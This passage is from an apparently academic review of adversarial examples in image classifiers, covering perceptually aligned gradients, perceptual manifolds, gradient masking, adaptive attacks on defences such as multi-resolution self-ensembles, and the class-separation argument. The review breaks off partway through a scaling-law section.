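Suppose one feature, "stroke", has mean ±2 and standard deviation 1, and another, "texture", has mean ±0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. They predict the class equally well because each feature's means lie two standard deviations from the midpoint. Dividing each mean by its variance gives the ordinary classifier a weight of 2 on stroke and 20 on texture. The formula gives the other rows.

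| Training | Weight on stroke | Weight on texture | Distance from class mean to boundary | Angle between gradient and the line joining the classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.00 | 20.0 | 0.40 | 79° | 99.8% |
| Adversarial, λ = 10 | 1.68 | 1.46 | 1.64 | 35° | 98.5% |
| Adversarial, λ = 1 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 1.99 | 8° | 98.0% |

A typical member of the +1 class lies at (2, 0.2). The shortest successful attack on the ordinary classifier moves it to (1.96, −0.20), which reverses the texture and hardly changes the stroke. The shortest successful attack on the classifier with λ = 1 moves it to (0.06, −0.26), where the stroke is almost gone. Moving the same distance again in that direction would produce something close to a typical member of the other class. Accuracy falls by nearly two points because the classifier with λ = 1 relies much less on the texture, which is a useful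 feature.

In the model, a perturbation counts as visible if it is large in ℓ2, but a readable stroke and a faint haze can have the same ℓ2 size. The model shows why the gradient turns towards the other class, but we still need Tsipras and colleagues' argument about shared blind spots to explain why people recognise what is left.

Researchers also disagree about whether reversing a non-robust feature preserves the true class. Tsipras and colleagues used a similar toy problem, with one fairly reliable feature and many weak ones, to argue that no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack in this problem doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. In its two-feature version, the first feature matches the label 90% of the time and the second has mean ±3 and standard deviation 1. The attack moves a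 point from (−1, 3) to (−1, −3), where the other class is about 590 million times as likely as the original one. The attack has therefore changed the true class if the data distribution decides it, but not if people decide it and can't see the second feature. The same question applies to the relabelled CIFAR-10 pictures, whose perturbations are label-preserving if the true label is what people would say.

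### The effect without adversarial training

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, looked for recognisable perturbations in networks that had never been trained on attacks. They used randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of a picture and averages the network's scores over them. The underlying ImageNet network had been trained on pictures with Gaussian noise. They then ran a targeted attack with an ℓ2 bound of 40, which is about a tenth of the pixel range for each pixel value if spread evenly over a standard ImageNet input.

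Targeted attacks on a smoothed network produced images that resembled the target class, as did attacks on an adversarially trained network, while attacks on an undefended network produced only noise. With more smoothing, the attack tended to produce a single object, and with less, it scattered parts of the target across the image. The images often lacked overall coherence. One "solar dish", for example, consisted of several overlapping dishes. Kaur and colleagues introduced the term "perceptually aligned gradients" for this resemblance to the target class.

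Other ways of making models robust produce similar results. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that the gradients of 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can't change faster than their input, point towards the nearest real example of another class. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that more robust face-recognition models generally had more recognisable gradients, which traced the eyes, nose and mouth in the adversarially trained models. A good explanation therefore can't depend on anything specific to PGD training.

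Smoothing suggests one possible explanation. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so noise that varies from point to point cancels out and anything consistent remains. Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, applied the same idea across networks. For each picture, they averaged 2,700 perturbations, using ten noisy copies of the picture for each of 270 ordinary ImageNet networks. Twelve people then viewed the averaged perturbations alone, with the brightness reversed, and chose among 20 classes. Excluding the best and worst score in each group, they picked the original picture's class 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% expected from guessing.

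Those people recognised the original object, since untargeted attacks work partly by subtracting the features that identify it. This is different from drawing a new class, but it still counts against the view that perturbations against ordinary networks consist entirely of things people can't see. The averaged perturbations also reduced the accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2%, while perturbations from a single network reduced it only to 63.3%. The recognisable part seems to be much of the reason attacks transfer between networks.

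### Robustness off the data manifold

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain the effect geometrically. Real photographs occupy a thin region, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible pixel arrays. Some small changes to a photograph produce another plausible photograph, and the rest move it off the manifold. The classifier's gradient can likewise be split into a part along the manifold and a part pointing off it.

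For very small Gaussian noise, the share of the squared change in the output that comes from the off-manifold part of the noise provably equals the off-manifold part's share of the gradient's squared length. If the gradient's on-manifold part has length 3 and its off-manifold part has length 4, the off-manifold share is 16/25, or 64%, and a plot of the gradient would look mostly like static. If training shrinks the off-manifold part to 1, its share falls to 10%. Being relatively insensitive to off-manifold noise is therefore the same as having a gradient that looks like a plausible change to a photograph.

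A penalty on the gradient's length applies equally in all directions, but training shrinks the off-manifold part in particular. The classifier needs some on-manifold gradient to tell the classes apart, so shrinking that part raises the ordinary loss. Training can shrink the off-manifold part without raising this loss, because the training pictures don't vary in those directions.

Srinivas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, randomised smoothing and adversarial training, each at a range of strengths. As strength increased, sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell steadily while sensitivity to on-manifold noise stayed roughly constant. Beyond some point, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped sharply with it. They also compared the classifiers' gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator that estimates how to make a picture more typical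 of its class. The similarity rose with robustness, peaked at a moderate level and then declined, which the shared-blind-spot argument alone would not predict.

Srinivas and colleagues say they have no rigorous account of why robust training produces off-manifold robustness, and they had to estimate both the manifold and the ideal gradient with other neural networks. Aligned gradients may also cause robustness, since Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained directly for aligned gradients and found that robustness rose.

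This account also differs from that of Ilyas and colleagues, in which non-robust features help to predict the label and ignoring them should therefore reduce accuracy. A direction in which the data never vary can't help to predict the label, so a classifier can ignore it without losing accuracy. Adversarial training usually does reduce accuracy on untouched photographs, which suggests that it removes at least some useful features along with the sensitivity to useless directions.

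### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look beyond the neighbourhood of real photographs. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to c with more than 90% confidence:

$$\mathrm{PM}_c = \{\,x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\,\}$$

To sample an image of class c, the procedure starts from random noise, follows the gradient that raises the log-probability of c, and clips the pixel values to the allowed range after each step. It stops when the confidence passes 90%, with no limit on how far the search can go.

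They then measure how many directions the samples spread out in. Their main measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances v₁, v₂, … of the samples along their principal axes:

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j v_j\right)^2}{\sum_j v_j^2}$$

Two directions with equal variance give d = 2. If the variances are 9 and 1, d is 100/82, or about 1.2, because one direction has most of the variance. So d is an effective dimension. Strictly, the set has all 3,072 dimensions for any CIFAR-10 network, since a tiny change in any direction leaves the confidence above 90%.

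The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072 for an undefended network with 94.78% accuracy, about 250 for the most robust networks, and about 10 for real photographs of one class. On ImageNet the gap was wider, with more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions for an ordinary network and about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, had perceptual manifolds just as large, and their dimension was about the same for a string of gibberish as for "a photo of a bedroom".

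Salvatore and colleagues also inspected the samples, and nearly all looked like noise. The table lists the four CIFAR-10 networks they chose as illustrations.

| Robust accuracy | Classes with recognisable samples | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | About 3,060 on average |
| 43.21% | None | 1,397 to 3,016 across classes |
| 60.04% | Dog, horse | 307 and 289 |
| 71.07% | Horse, dog, deer | 140, 133 and 80 |

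So even a very robust network assigns high confidence to many images that mean nothing to people. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, because an attack that starts near real pictures can produce something recognisable even when a search from pure noise does not. Tsipras and colleagues started from photographs. To generate pictures from scratch, Kaur and colleagues started from random images with the colour statistics of the target class.

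Salvatore and colleagues go further and propose that high dimension causes adversarial examples. If the "cat" set extends in almost every direction, any picture will lie close to it. They show this in a toy model where the set is an ellipsoid in 3,072-dimensional space. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from low to full, its expected squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50.

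The evidence from trained networks is correlational. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds had higher robust accuracy, and a search starting from noise had to travel further to reach their manifolds. But robust training could lower the dimension and raise the accuracy without one causing the other, and the study didn't test whether lowering the dimension directly makes a network more robust.

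The method of measurement also links the two quantities. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. In an undefended network, the search changes its starting noise so little that the results are still almost pure noise, so we should expect a figure near 3,060. That figure largely reflects the fact that tiny changes can make such a network highly confident in any class. The figures for robust networks are more informative because the search has to change the images much more.

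### Data features or bugs?

The explanation from non-robust features works only if attacks exploit patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a counterexample by Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples, which he called bugs, that fool one network but not others. A new network trained on these examples with the target labels learns nothing that helps on real pictures. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are real features. According to *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), it found that they help in supervised classification but perform poorly in self-supervised and transfer learning.

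Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* that both kinds of attack exist, and they measure how common each one is. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. If a perturbation also changes the copies' outputs about as much as a real change of class would, it has probably altered a feature of the data. If it barely changes their outputs, it has exploited a quirk of the attacked network. The table shows the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that changed the copies' outputs by less than a tenth as much as a real change of class would.

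| Perturbation bound | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

Small attacks often rely on bugs, and large ones almost always alter data features. Crawford and colleagues also estimated that altering data features takes an average max-norm change of about 3/255 for ordinary networks and 13/255 for adversarially trained ones. The second figure is well above the usual bound of 8/255, which fits the finding that recognisable changes appear when the attack exceeds the bound used in training. However, we can't use the copies to determine what people would recognise, because at 8/255 nearly every successful attack on an ordinary network alters data features and still looks like noise.

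Removing bugs is also different from making features robust. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a model towards weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It cut the share of bugs at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%, but did not affect how large a change was needed to alter data features. If the explanation from non-robust features is right, this method alone should not produce recognisable perturbations, but Crawford and colleagues did not test that.

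*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers an explanation that could cover both kinds of attack. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. Suppose the "top stroke" direction overlaps by 0.1 with 50 unrelated features. Raising each of those by 0.05 adds 0.25 to "top stroke" without drawing any stroke. The perturbation looks like static because it combines small amounts of many unrelated features. With less overlap, the attacker would have to add something closer to an actual stroke.

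Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions, using small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. Increasing superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, an image classifier of realistic size, they had no way to reduce superposition directly, so they could test only the effect of robustness on superposition. A sparse autoencoder, a tool meant to break a network's activity into separate features, reconstructed the activity of robust versions more accurately, which they take as a sign that the features overlap less. A much stronger test of their explanation would be to reduce superposition without any adversarial training and check whether perturbations begin to look like the target class.

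## Do recognisable perturbations show that a classifier is robust?

Adversarially trained classifiers often yield perturbations in which people can recognise the target class. Such perturbations are good evidence of robustness only if fragile classifiers rarely produce them. They would be a convenient sign, because robust accuracy is hard to measure and a weak attack can overstate it, whereas anyone can look at a perturbed photograph and see whether a rabbit, for example, has appeared in it. Several teams have built defences with recognisable perturbations as a goal or a selling point, and attacks on those defences test whether such perturbations indicate robustness.

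### Classifying digits by redrawing them

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) argued that even MNIST's handwritten digits were an unsolved problem. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network resisted max-norm attacks, but small ℓ2 changes that made little sense to people still fooled it. Schott and colleagues would consider MNIST solved once a model reached 99% accuracy and its adversarial examples looked as if they could belong to either class. This is a weaker requirement than Matyasko and Chau's, because the altered digit only has to be ambiguous rather than a convincing 7.

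Their model, analysis by synthesis, has a separate image generator for each digit. Each generator is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to draw pictures from a short list of numbers called a code. To classify a picture x, the model searches for the code z with which each generator best redraws x, and gives class y the score

$$\ell_y(x) = \max_{z}\left[-\frac{\lVert G_y(z) - x\rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2} - \mathrm{KL}(z)\right] + C$$

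Here G_y(z) is the drawing, σ is a fixed scale, KL(z) is a penalty on unusual codes and C is a constant. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. For each generator, the search tries 8,000 random codes and refines the best one with 50 gradient steps.

This design limits what a small perturbation can do. Suppose the closest 1 the model can generate is at an ℓ2 distance of 3 from the picture, and the closest 7 is at a distance of 6. If we ignore the penalty on codes, a perturbation of size ε can move the picture at most ε further from that 1 and at most ε closer to any 7. The answer can't change until 3 + ε equals 6 − ε, so the attacker needs a perturbation of at least 1.5. The most efficient perturbation moves the picture towards the closest 7, so we should expect the result to look partly like a 7.

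Schott and colleagues ran many attacks and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each picture. They also tested a binary version of the model, which rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying. The table gives the accuracy that remained within three bounds.

| Model | Unaltered | ℓ2 size up to 1.5 | Max norm up to 0.3 | Up to 12 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
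| Adversarially trained | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Binary version | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

Researchers judged by eye that the smallest ℓ2 perturbations that fooled the analysis-by-synthesis model put the image near the boundary between two digits. Yet the same model kept only 8% accuracy under max-norm attacks of size 0.3, while the adversarially trained network kept 88%. This is because the analysis-by-synthesis model's scoring formula uses squared pixel distance. Changing each of the 784 pixels by 0.23 normally leaves a digit readable, but the change has an ℓ2 size of 6.4, far more than the 2.3 that was typically enough to fool the model. So a model can have meaningful-looking perturbations under one norm and be very fragile under another.

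The search for codes also blocks ordinary gradient calculations, and Schott and colleagues admit that this may have given their model an unfair advantage. To compensate, they estimated gradients numerically, used attacks that need only the model's decisions, and wrote an attack for this model that moves the picture in small steps towards the best drawing of another digit. They also calculated a lower limit on robustness, assuming the search finds the best drawings. That limit averaged 0.69 in ℓ2, while the best attacks needed a median perturbation of 2.3, so a better attack might succeed with much smaller changes.

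The approach didn't carry over easily to photographs. A preliminary version for CIFAR-10 classified only 54% of unaltered test pictures correctly.

### Deflected attacks

Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, wanted attackers to have to produce images that people would also assign to the target class. They called such attacks "deflected" because the classifier's label then matches the one people would give, so the attack has not fooled it.

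The classifier uses capsules, which are groups of units whose joint output is a vector. The vector's length indicates how strongly a class is present, and its direction encodes details such as pose. The classifier outputs the class whose capsule has the longest vector. A second network redraws the input from that vector and some background capsules. An extra training loss encourages the classifier to put the redrawing in the same class as the input.

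The system flags an input as an attack if the redrawing differs too much from the input, if another class's capsule gives a closer redrawing, or if the classifier assigns the redrawing to a different class. To get a 4 classified as a 3 without being detected, a perturbation therefore has to make the network draw something that looks like a 3 and also matches the perturbed image. The easiest way to do this may be to make the image itself look like a 3.

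To test the system, Qin and colleagues wrote an attack that alternates between fooling the classifier and fooling the detectors. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255 and the detectors set to flag 5% of unaltered pictures, 28.9% of these attacks fooled the classifier and escaped detection. Attacks designed for two earlier detection methods did both 97.8% and 98.4% of the time.

Qin and colleagues then asked Mechanical Turk workers to label 1,500 pictures based on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, with five workers per picture. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 16/255. In the black-box setting, the attacker works from a separately trained copy of the network. Among pictures on which all five workers agreed, people saw the target digit in 69.7% of the successful, undetected black-box attacks, compared with 14.3% for an ordinary network.

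The classifier itself was not robust. Plain PGD with full access to the classifier made it output the target class in 96% of attempts on SVHN, so most of the protection came from the detectors. The labelling study also covered only attacks that had passed a filter designed to remove pictures unlike the target class. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019), an earlier paper by much the same team, found that success against such networks depended heavily on how much the original picture already resembled the target class. Some of the digits that passed the filter may therefore have needed little change to look like the target class.

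When the attacker had full access to the network, fewer of the surviving pictures resembled the target class. This weakens the inference from recognisable perturbations to robustness, because a better-informed attacker found more perturbations that fooled the network but not people. On CIFAR-10, even with a much larger bound of 25/255, Qin and colleagues showed one selected success per class and acknowledged that the attacks did not reliably resemble the target.

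### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

A weak attack can make a fragile model look robust, and gradient masking is a common reason. Suppose a classifier scores "cat" 2 points above "dog". Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of its answers, so the model is as fragile as before. But the lead is now 200 points, and the probability of "dog" is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in single precision. The gradient of the loss is then zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. In a simple adaptive attack, an attacker who knows about the multiplication divides the scores by 100 and runs PGD as usual.

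Masking can be much harder to spot. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small denoising network in front of a fixed classifier and trained it adversarially for at most one pass through the data, at a very low learning rate. Nothing in this front end obviously blocks gradients, yet a 50-step PGD attack with five restarts lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points. An attack that replaced the front end with a simpler approximation when computing gradients succeeded nearly every time.

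Attacks that use no gradients exposed part of the weakness, but Boytsov and colleagues could also block those by choosing one of three such models at random for each query. On CIFAR-10, one such ensemble, built on adversarially trained classifiers, scored 90.8% under AutoAttack but 18.2% under an adaptive attack. Its AutoAttack score is about 15 points above that of the best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey of RobustBench. AutoAttack has a version for randomised models, but it contains only gradient attacks, so it is poorly suited to a randomised model that masks its gradients.

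Recognisable perturbations seem to guard against this mistake. If following the gradient produces a picture of a rabbit, the gradient evidently contains useful information, and one might conclude that an attack based on it would find any adversarial examples that exist.

### The multi-resolution self-ensemble

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) stated the inference as the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, which holds that a model will resist attacks if people can usually make sense of the perturbations that do fool it. They built a classifier to support the hypothesis.

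The classifier receives several versions of each picture at once. For CIFAR pictures, these are 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, enlarged to the same size and stacked. Each version also gets random noise, a shift of up to three pixels and small changes in contrast and colour. The idea came from the human eye, which constantly makes small movements, so people never classify a single frozen frame.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also noticed that an attack on a network's final answer leaves most of its earlier layers unaffected. When an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, a simple classifier trained on the activity of a middle layer usually still outputs "dog". They therefore attached such a classifier to each layer and combined the predictions into what they called a self-ensemble.

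Simple averaging would let one badly fooled layer outvote the rest, so they used a rule called CrossMax. Suppose three predictors score a picture of a dog. They give "dog" 3, 2 and 0, and "car" 1, 1 and 9, because an attack has fooled the third predictor. The averages are 1.7 for "dog" and 3.7 for "car", so averaging gives the wrong answer. CrossMax works as follows:

- It subtracts each predictor's highest score from all of that predictor's scores. This leaves 0, 0 and −9 for "dog", and −2, −1 and 0 for "car".
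- It subtracts each class's highest score across the predictors, which changes nothing in this example.
- It takes the median for each class, giving 0 for "dog" and −1 for "car". For a self-ensemble, it uses the third-highest score instead.

The answer is "dog" again, and the attacker has to fool a second predictor to change it. The predictor that supplies the deciding score can change as the attack proceeds. Fort and Lakshminarayanan saw this as an advantage because the attacker's target keeps changing. These changes can also make the gradient misleading, since at any moment it describes only the predictors that currently decide the result. They considered this possibility, tested the rule's components, and concluded that accidental gradient masking was very unlikely.

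They fine-tuned a large network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and tested it with AutoAttack's version for randomised models. The table shows their reported robust accuracy at 8/255, on samples of 128 or 512 test pictures.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-resolution input only | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| With self-ensemble | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| Three self-ensembles combined | 71.9% | 48.2% |
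| Three self-ensembles, with light adversarial training | 78.1% | 51.3% |
| Best model on RobustBench at the time | 73.7% | 42.7% |

With changes of up to 128/255, an attack on the multi-resolution model turned a pear into two apples and a white cloud into snow on a mountain. Starting from a plain grey square, the same procedure produced recognisable objects for this model, but only suggestive patterns for the leading adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model. If recognisable perturbations were a reliable sign of robustness, the multi-resolution model should have been the more robust of the two.

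### The disputed evaluation

In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (November 2024), Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues attributed the defence's high scores to gradient masking and reported that an adaptive attack reduced its robust accuracy almost to zero.

That first result was wrong. Stanislav Fort got inconsistent results when he tried to reproduce it with his own code, and he traced the problem to an error in the original program (*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort 2025). The attack ran for up to 20 rounds. Each round limited its changes to 8/255, but measured them from the previous round's output instead of from the original picture. The perturbation reached about 30.5/255 after four rounds and could reach 160/255 after 20. A perturbation of 160/255 is enough to turn any picture uniformly grey, so the near-zero figure was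 not evidence about robustness at 8/255. Zhang and a senior colleague, Florian Tramèr, acknowledged the mistake within days.

Zhang and colleagues then corrected the attack and reran it within the proper bound. The defence's robust accuracy no longer fell to zero, but most of its claimed robustness was still lost. Robust accuracy dropped from 61.8% to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.9% to 13.6% on CIFAR-100. They used 100 images from each dataset, so the sampling error on each of the lower figures is about three percentage points, much smaller than the drops of 51 and 34 points.

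In the model's defence, Fort said that Zhang and colleagues had attacked a demonstration version from a public notebook, and that a stronger version, which used all 54 layers of the large network, kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 in a preliminary test with properly bounded adaptive attacks. That is an improvement over 13.6%, but well short of the 46% to 48% that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported. On these figures, the model with the more recognisable perturbations was less robust than the adversarially trained one it had seemed to beat.

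Fort also questions the scoring. At a lecture in Lausanne, he showed the audience two pictures that had fooled the stronger model with perturbations of at most 8/255, and gave them a short list of classes to choose from. Most people chose "road" for the picture originally labelled "house" and "mountain" for the one labelled "sea", the same answers the model had given. A benchmark would count both of the model's answers as failures, even though most of the audience agreed with them.

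If such cases are common, robust accuracy understates how good the model is. The self-ensemble classified about 66% of unaltered CIFAR-100 pictures correctly. If the demonstration version did about as well, the corrected attack turned about 52 correct answers per 100 pictures into errors. To raise the score from 13.6% back to the 47.9% originally claimed, people would have to agree with the model's new answer in about 34 of those 52 cases, or two-thirds.

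Two pictures are too few to establish a rate like that. Fort gives no vote counts and doesn't describe showing the audience the unaltered pictures for comparison. Small, blurry photographs can be ambiguous even without a perturbation. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their successful perturbations were interpretable, but the others are ordinary sensitivity-based errors.

### Training for recognisable gradients

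The failure of one defence doesn't mean that recognisable gradients contribute nothing to robustness. Ganz and colleagues tested this by training for them directly, with no perturbed pictures in the training set. They added a term to the ordinary loss that compares the classifier's gradient for each class t with a target direction g(x, t):

$$L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda \sum_{t}\Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x f_t(x),\; g(x,t)\big)\Big]$$

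Here f_t is the classifier's output for class t. The cosine depends only on direction, so the term doesn't directly reward shorter gradients, which earlier work had linked to robustness.

Nobody knows the correct direction. A simple choice is the direction from x towards the average picture of class t. A more elaborate one uses a diffusion model, which can estimate how to make a picture more typical of a given class and how to make it more typical of pictures in general. Subtracting the second estimate from the first leaves the direction that makes the class more likely. Ganz and colleagues tried both directions on CIFAR-10, with a standard convolutional network and with a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. They attacked all the models with AutoAttack.

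| Network and training | Unaltered | ℓ2 bound 0.5 | Max-norm bound 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Convolutional, class averages | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Convolutional, diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Convolutional, max-norm adversarial training | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |
| Transformer, ordinary | 80.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Transformer, class averages | 79.0% | 13.7% | 0.2% |
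| Transformer, diffusion model | 85.8% | 61.0% | 22.1% |
| Transformer, max-norm adversarial training | 62.2% | 42.8% | 24.6% |

Going from 0% to 24% without training on any attacks is a large effect, and a higher λ produced both more recognisable changes and more robustness. AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking is a less likely explanation than it would be under PGD alone. These results are good evidence that training for aligned gradients can make a network more robust.

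It may not give much robustness, however. Under perturbations of up to 8/255, the diffusion-trained convolutional network lost more than two-thirds of its correct answers, and the transformer trained on class averages lost nearly all of them. Someone shown only the diffusion-trained network's recognisable pictures could not have told whether its robust accuracy was 24% or 74%.

### Recognisable patterns from fragile networks

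Even undefended networks can yield recognisable perturbations if the attack searches for them in the right way. In *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020) looked for a single perturbation that would make a network assign many different pictures to one chosen class. They sampled 256 ImageNet photographs and followed the average gradient over small batches of them, so that the quirks of individual photographs would tend to cancel out. They gave extra weight to one "seed" picture.

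At regular intervals, they also refined the perturbation by passing it by itself through the network's convolutional layers, finding the regions that caused the most activity, amplifying those and removing the rest. After 300 iterations, the perturbations for VGG-16, an undefended network, contained clear shapes that people could associate with classes such as "nail" and "centipede". Three other undefended networks gave similar results. The perturbations had an ℓ2 size of at most 10, or about 7/255 per pixel value if spread evenly over a standard ImageNet input.

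Jalwana and colleagues concluded that ordinary networks are less misaligned with human perception than their noisy perturbations suggest. That seems right, and it fits the recognisable objects that Menn and colleagues obtained by averaging perturbations over hundreds of networks. But finding a perturbation for VGG-16 that looks like a centipede doesn't make the network any harder to fool, and an ordinary attack on a single photograph still works with meaningless noise.

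Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported a similar result in the same paper as their hypothesis. They wrote the perturbation as a sum of patterns at every resolution from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 and adjusted all of them together, with random noise and small shifts at each step. Attacking seven ordinary ImageNet classifiers jointly in this way produced recognisable pictures of the target classes. Attacking CLIP, which matches images to text, changed a portrait of Isaac Newton into a recognisable Albert Einstein. Attacking CLIP with a single full-resolution pattern and no noise or shifts produced only static.

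This suggests that the self-ensemble's input layer may produce much of the recognisable structure in the apples and mountains, whether or not the classifier behind it is robust. The layer makes low-resolution copies of the picture, so the gradient has to pass back through those copies to reach the pixels. Each copy spreads its part of the gradient over a block of neighbouring pixels, much as the multi-resolution attack does. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the structure comes from this.

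### How much the sign is worth

A recognisable perturbation is stronger evidence of robustness when fragile models rarely produce one. Suppose that one in ten proposed defences is robust, and that 90% of the robust ones yield recognisable perturbations. If only 5% of the fragile ones do so, seeing such a perturbation raises the probability of robustness from 10% to 67%. If 60% of the fragile ones do so, the probability rises only to 14%. The first case may be close to the situation in 2018, when researchers ran plain PGD on standard networks and found that the perturbations for undefended ones looked like static. The second is closer to what we should expect once designers build defences or attacks that favour recognisable pictures.

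Recognisability is also a poor way to rank models that are robust to some degree. Srinivas and colleagues found that alignment peaks at a moderate level of robustness, so a network with less recognisable gradients than another could be either less or more robust.

Finding many recognisable perturbations can't rule out a meaningless one that the attack missed. Even one perturbation that changes the classifier's answer while people still see the original class is a definite error. An evaluator who sees recognisable perturbations should therefore write an adaptive attack and look for successful perturbations that people would not notice.

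## Can perturbations within the usual bounds change what people see?

Robustness benchmarks assume that no perturbation within the bound changes what people see. Researchers have tested this assumption on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value. It seems to hold for most pictures and fail for at least a few per cent. Failures are much more common when the attacker is trying to fool a robust network than an ordinary one.

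### How far apart the classes are

The main evidence for the claim comes from distances between real pictures. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the max-norm distance from each picture in four image datasets to the nearest picture with a different label. The table gives the smallest distance in each dataset. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, leave out a handful of duplicated or very noisy pictures.

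| Dataset | Closest training pictures of different classes | Closest test and training pictures of different classes | Usual bound in their comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images of different classes are 0.212 apart, or 54/255. An attacker limited to 8/255 can cover less than a sixth of that distance.

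Yang and colleagues also proved that this kind of separation makes a perfectly robust classifier possible. Suppose every horse image is at least 2r from every dog image. If an attacker changes a horse image by at most r, it is still within r of a horse image and at least r from every dog image. A classifier that outputs the class of the nearest possible example will therefore keep the original label under any such perturbation. They concluded that the data do not force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

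The theorem covers every picture a class could contain, but the measurements cover only those in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledged this gap and argued that close pairs must at least be rare, since the test sets contain none.

But the perturbed picture that people would relabel doesn't have to be in any dataset. Suppose an attacker changes a photograph of a horse by 8/255 and people now call it a dog. No measurement of CIFAR-10 could have found the new picture, because it didn't exist yet. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) similarly notes that separation checks only whether a sample from another class lies within the radius.

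The max norm also exaggerates how much photographs differ in content. It is the largest of 3,072 differences, so one pixel on the edge of an object can determine the distance. Two photographs of the same horse, taken a moment apart, could easily differ by 54/255 in at least one pixel value.

The classifier in the proof would label the altered photograph "horse", because the nearest example is a horse. It would score perfectly on the benchmark, but everyone who looked at the picture would say the label was wrong. Yang and colleagues showed that the benchmark's labels don't contradict each other, since no picture lies within the bound of both a horse and a dog from the dataset. Human raters are needed to judge whether the labels still fit after an attack.

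### Relabelling the pictures that fooled a leading model

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put that question to raters in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They came to it while investigating why CIFAR-10, a small and easy dataset, was still so hard to defend, and whether larger networks and more data would be enough.

They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures, and fitted a formula to the loss:

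$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

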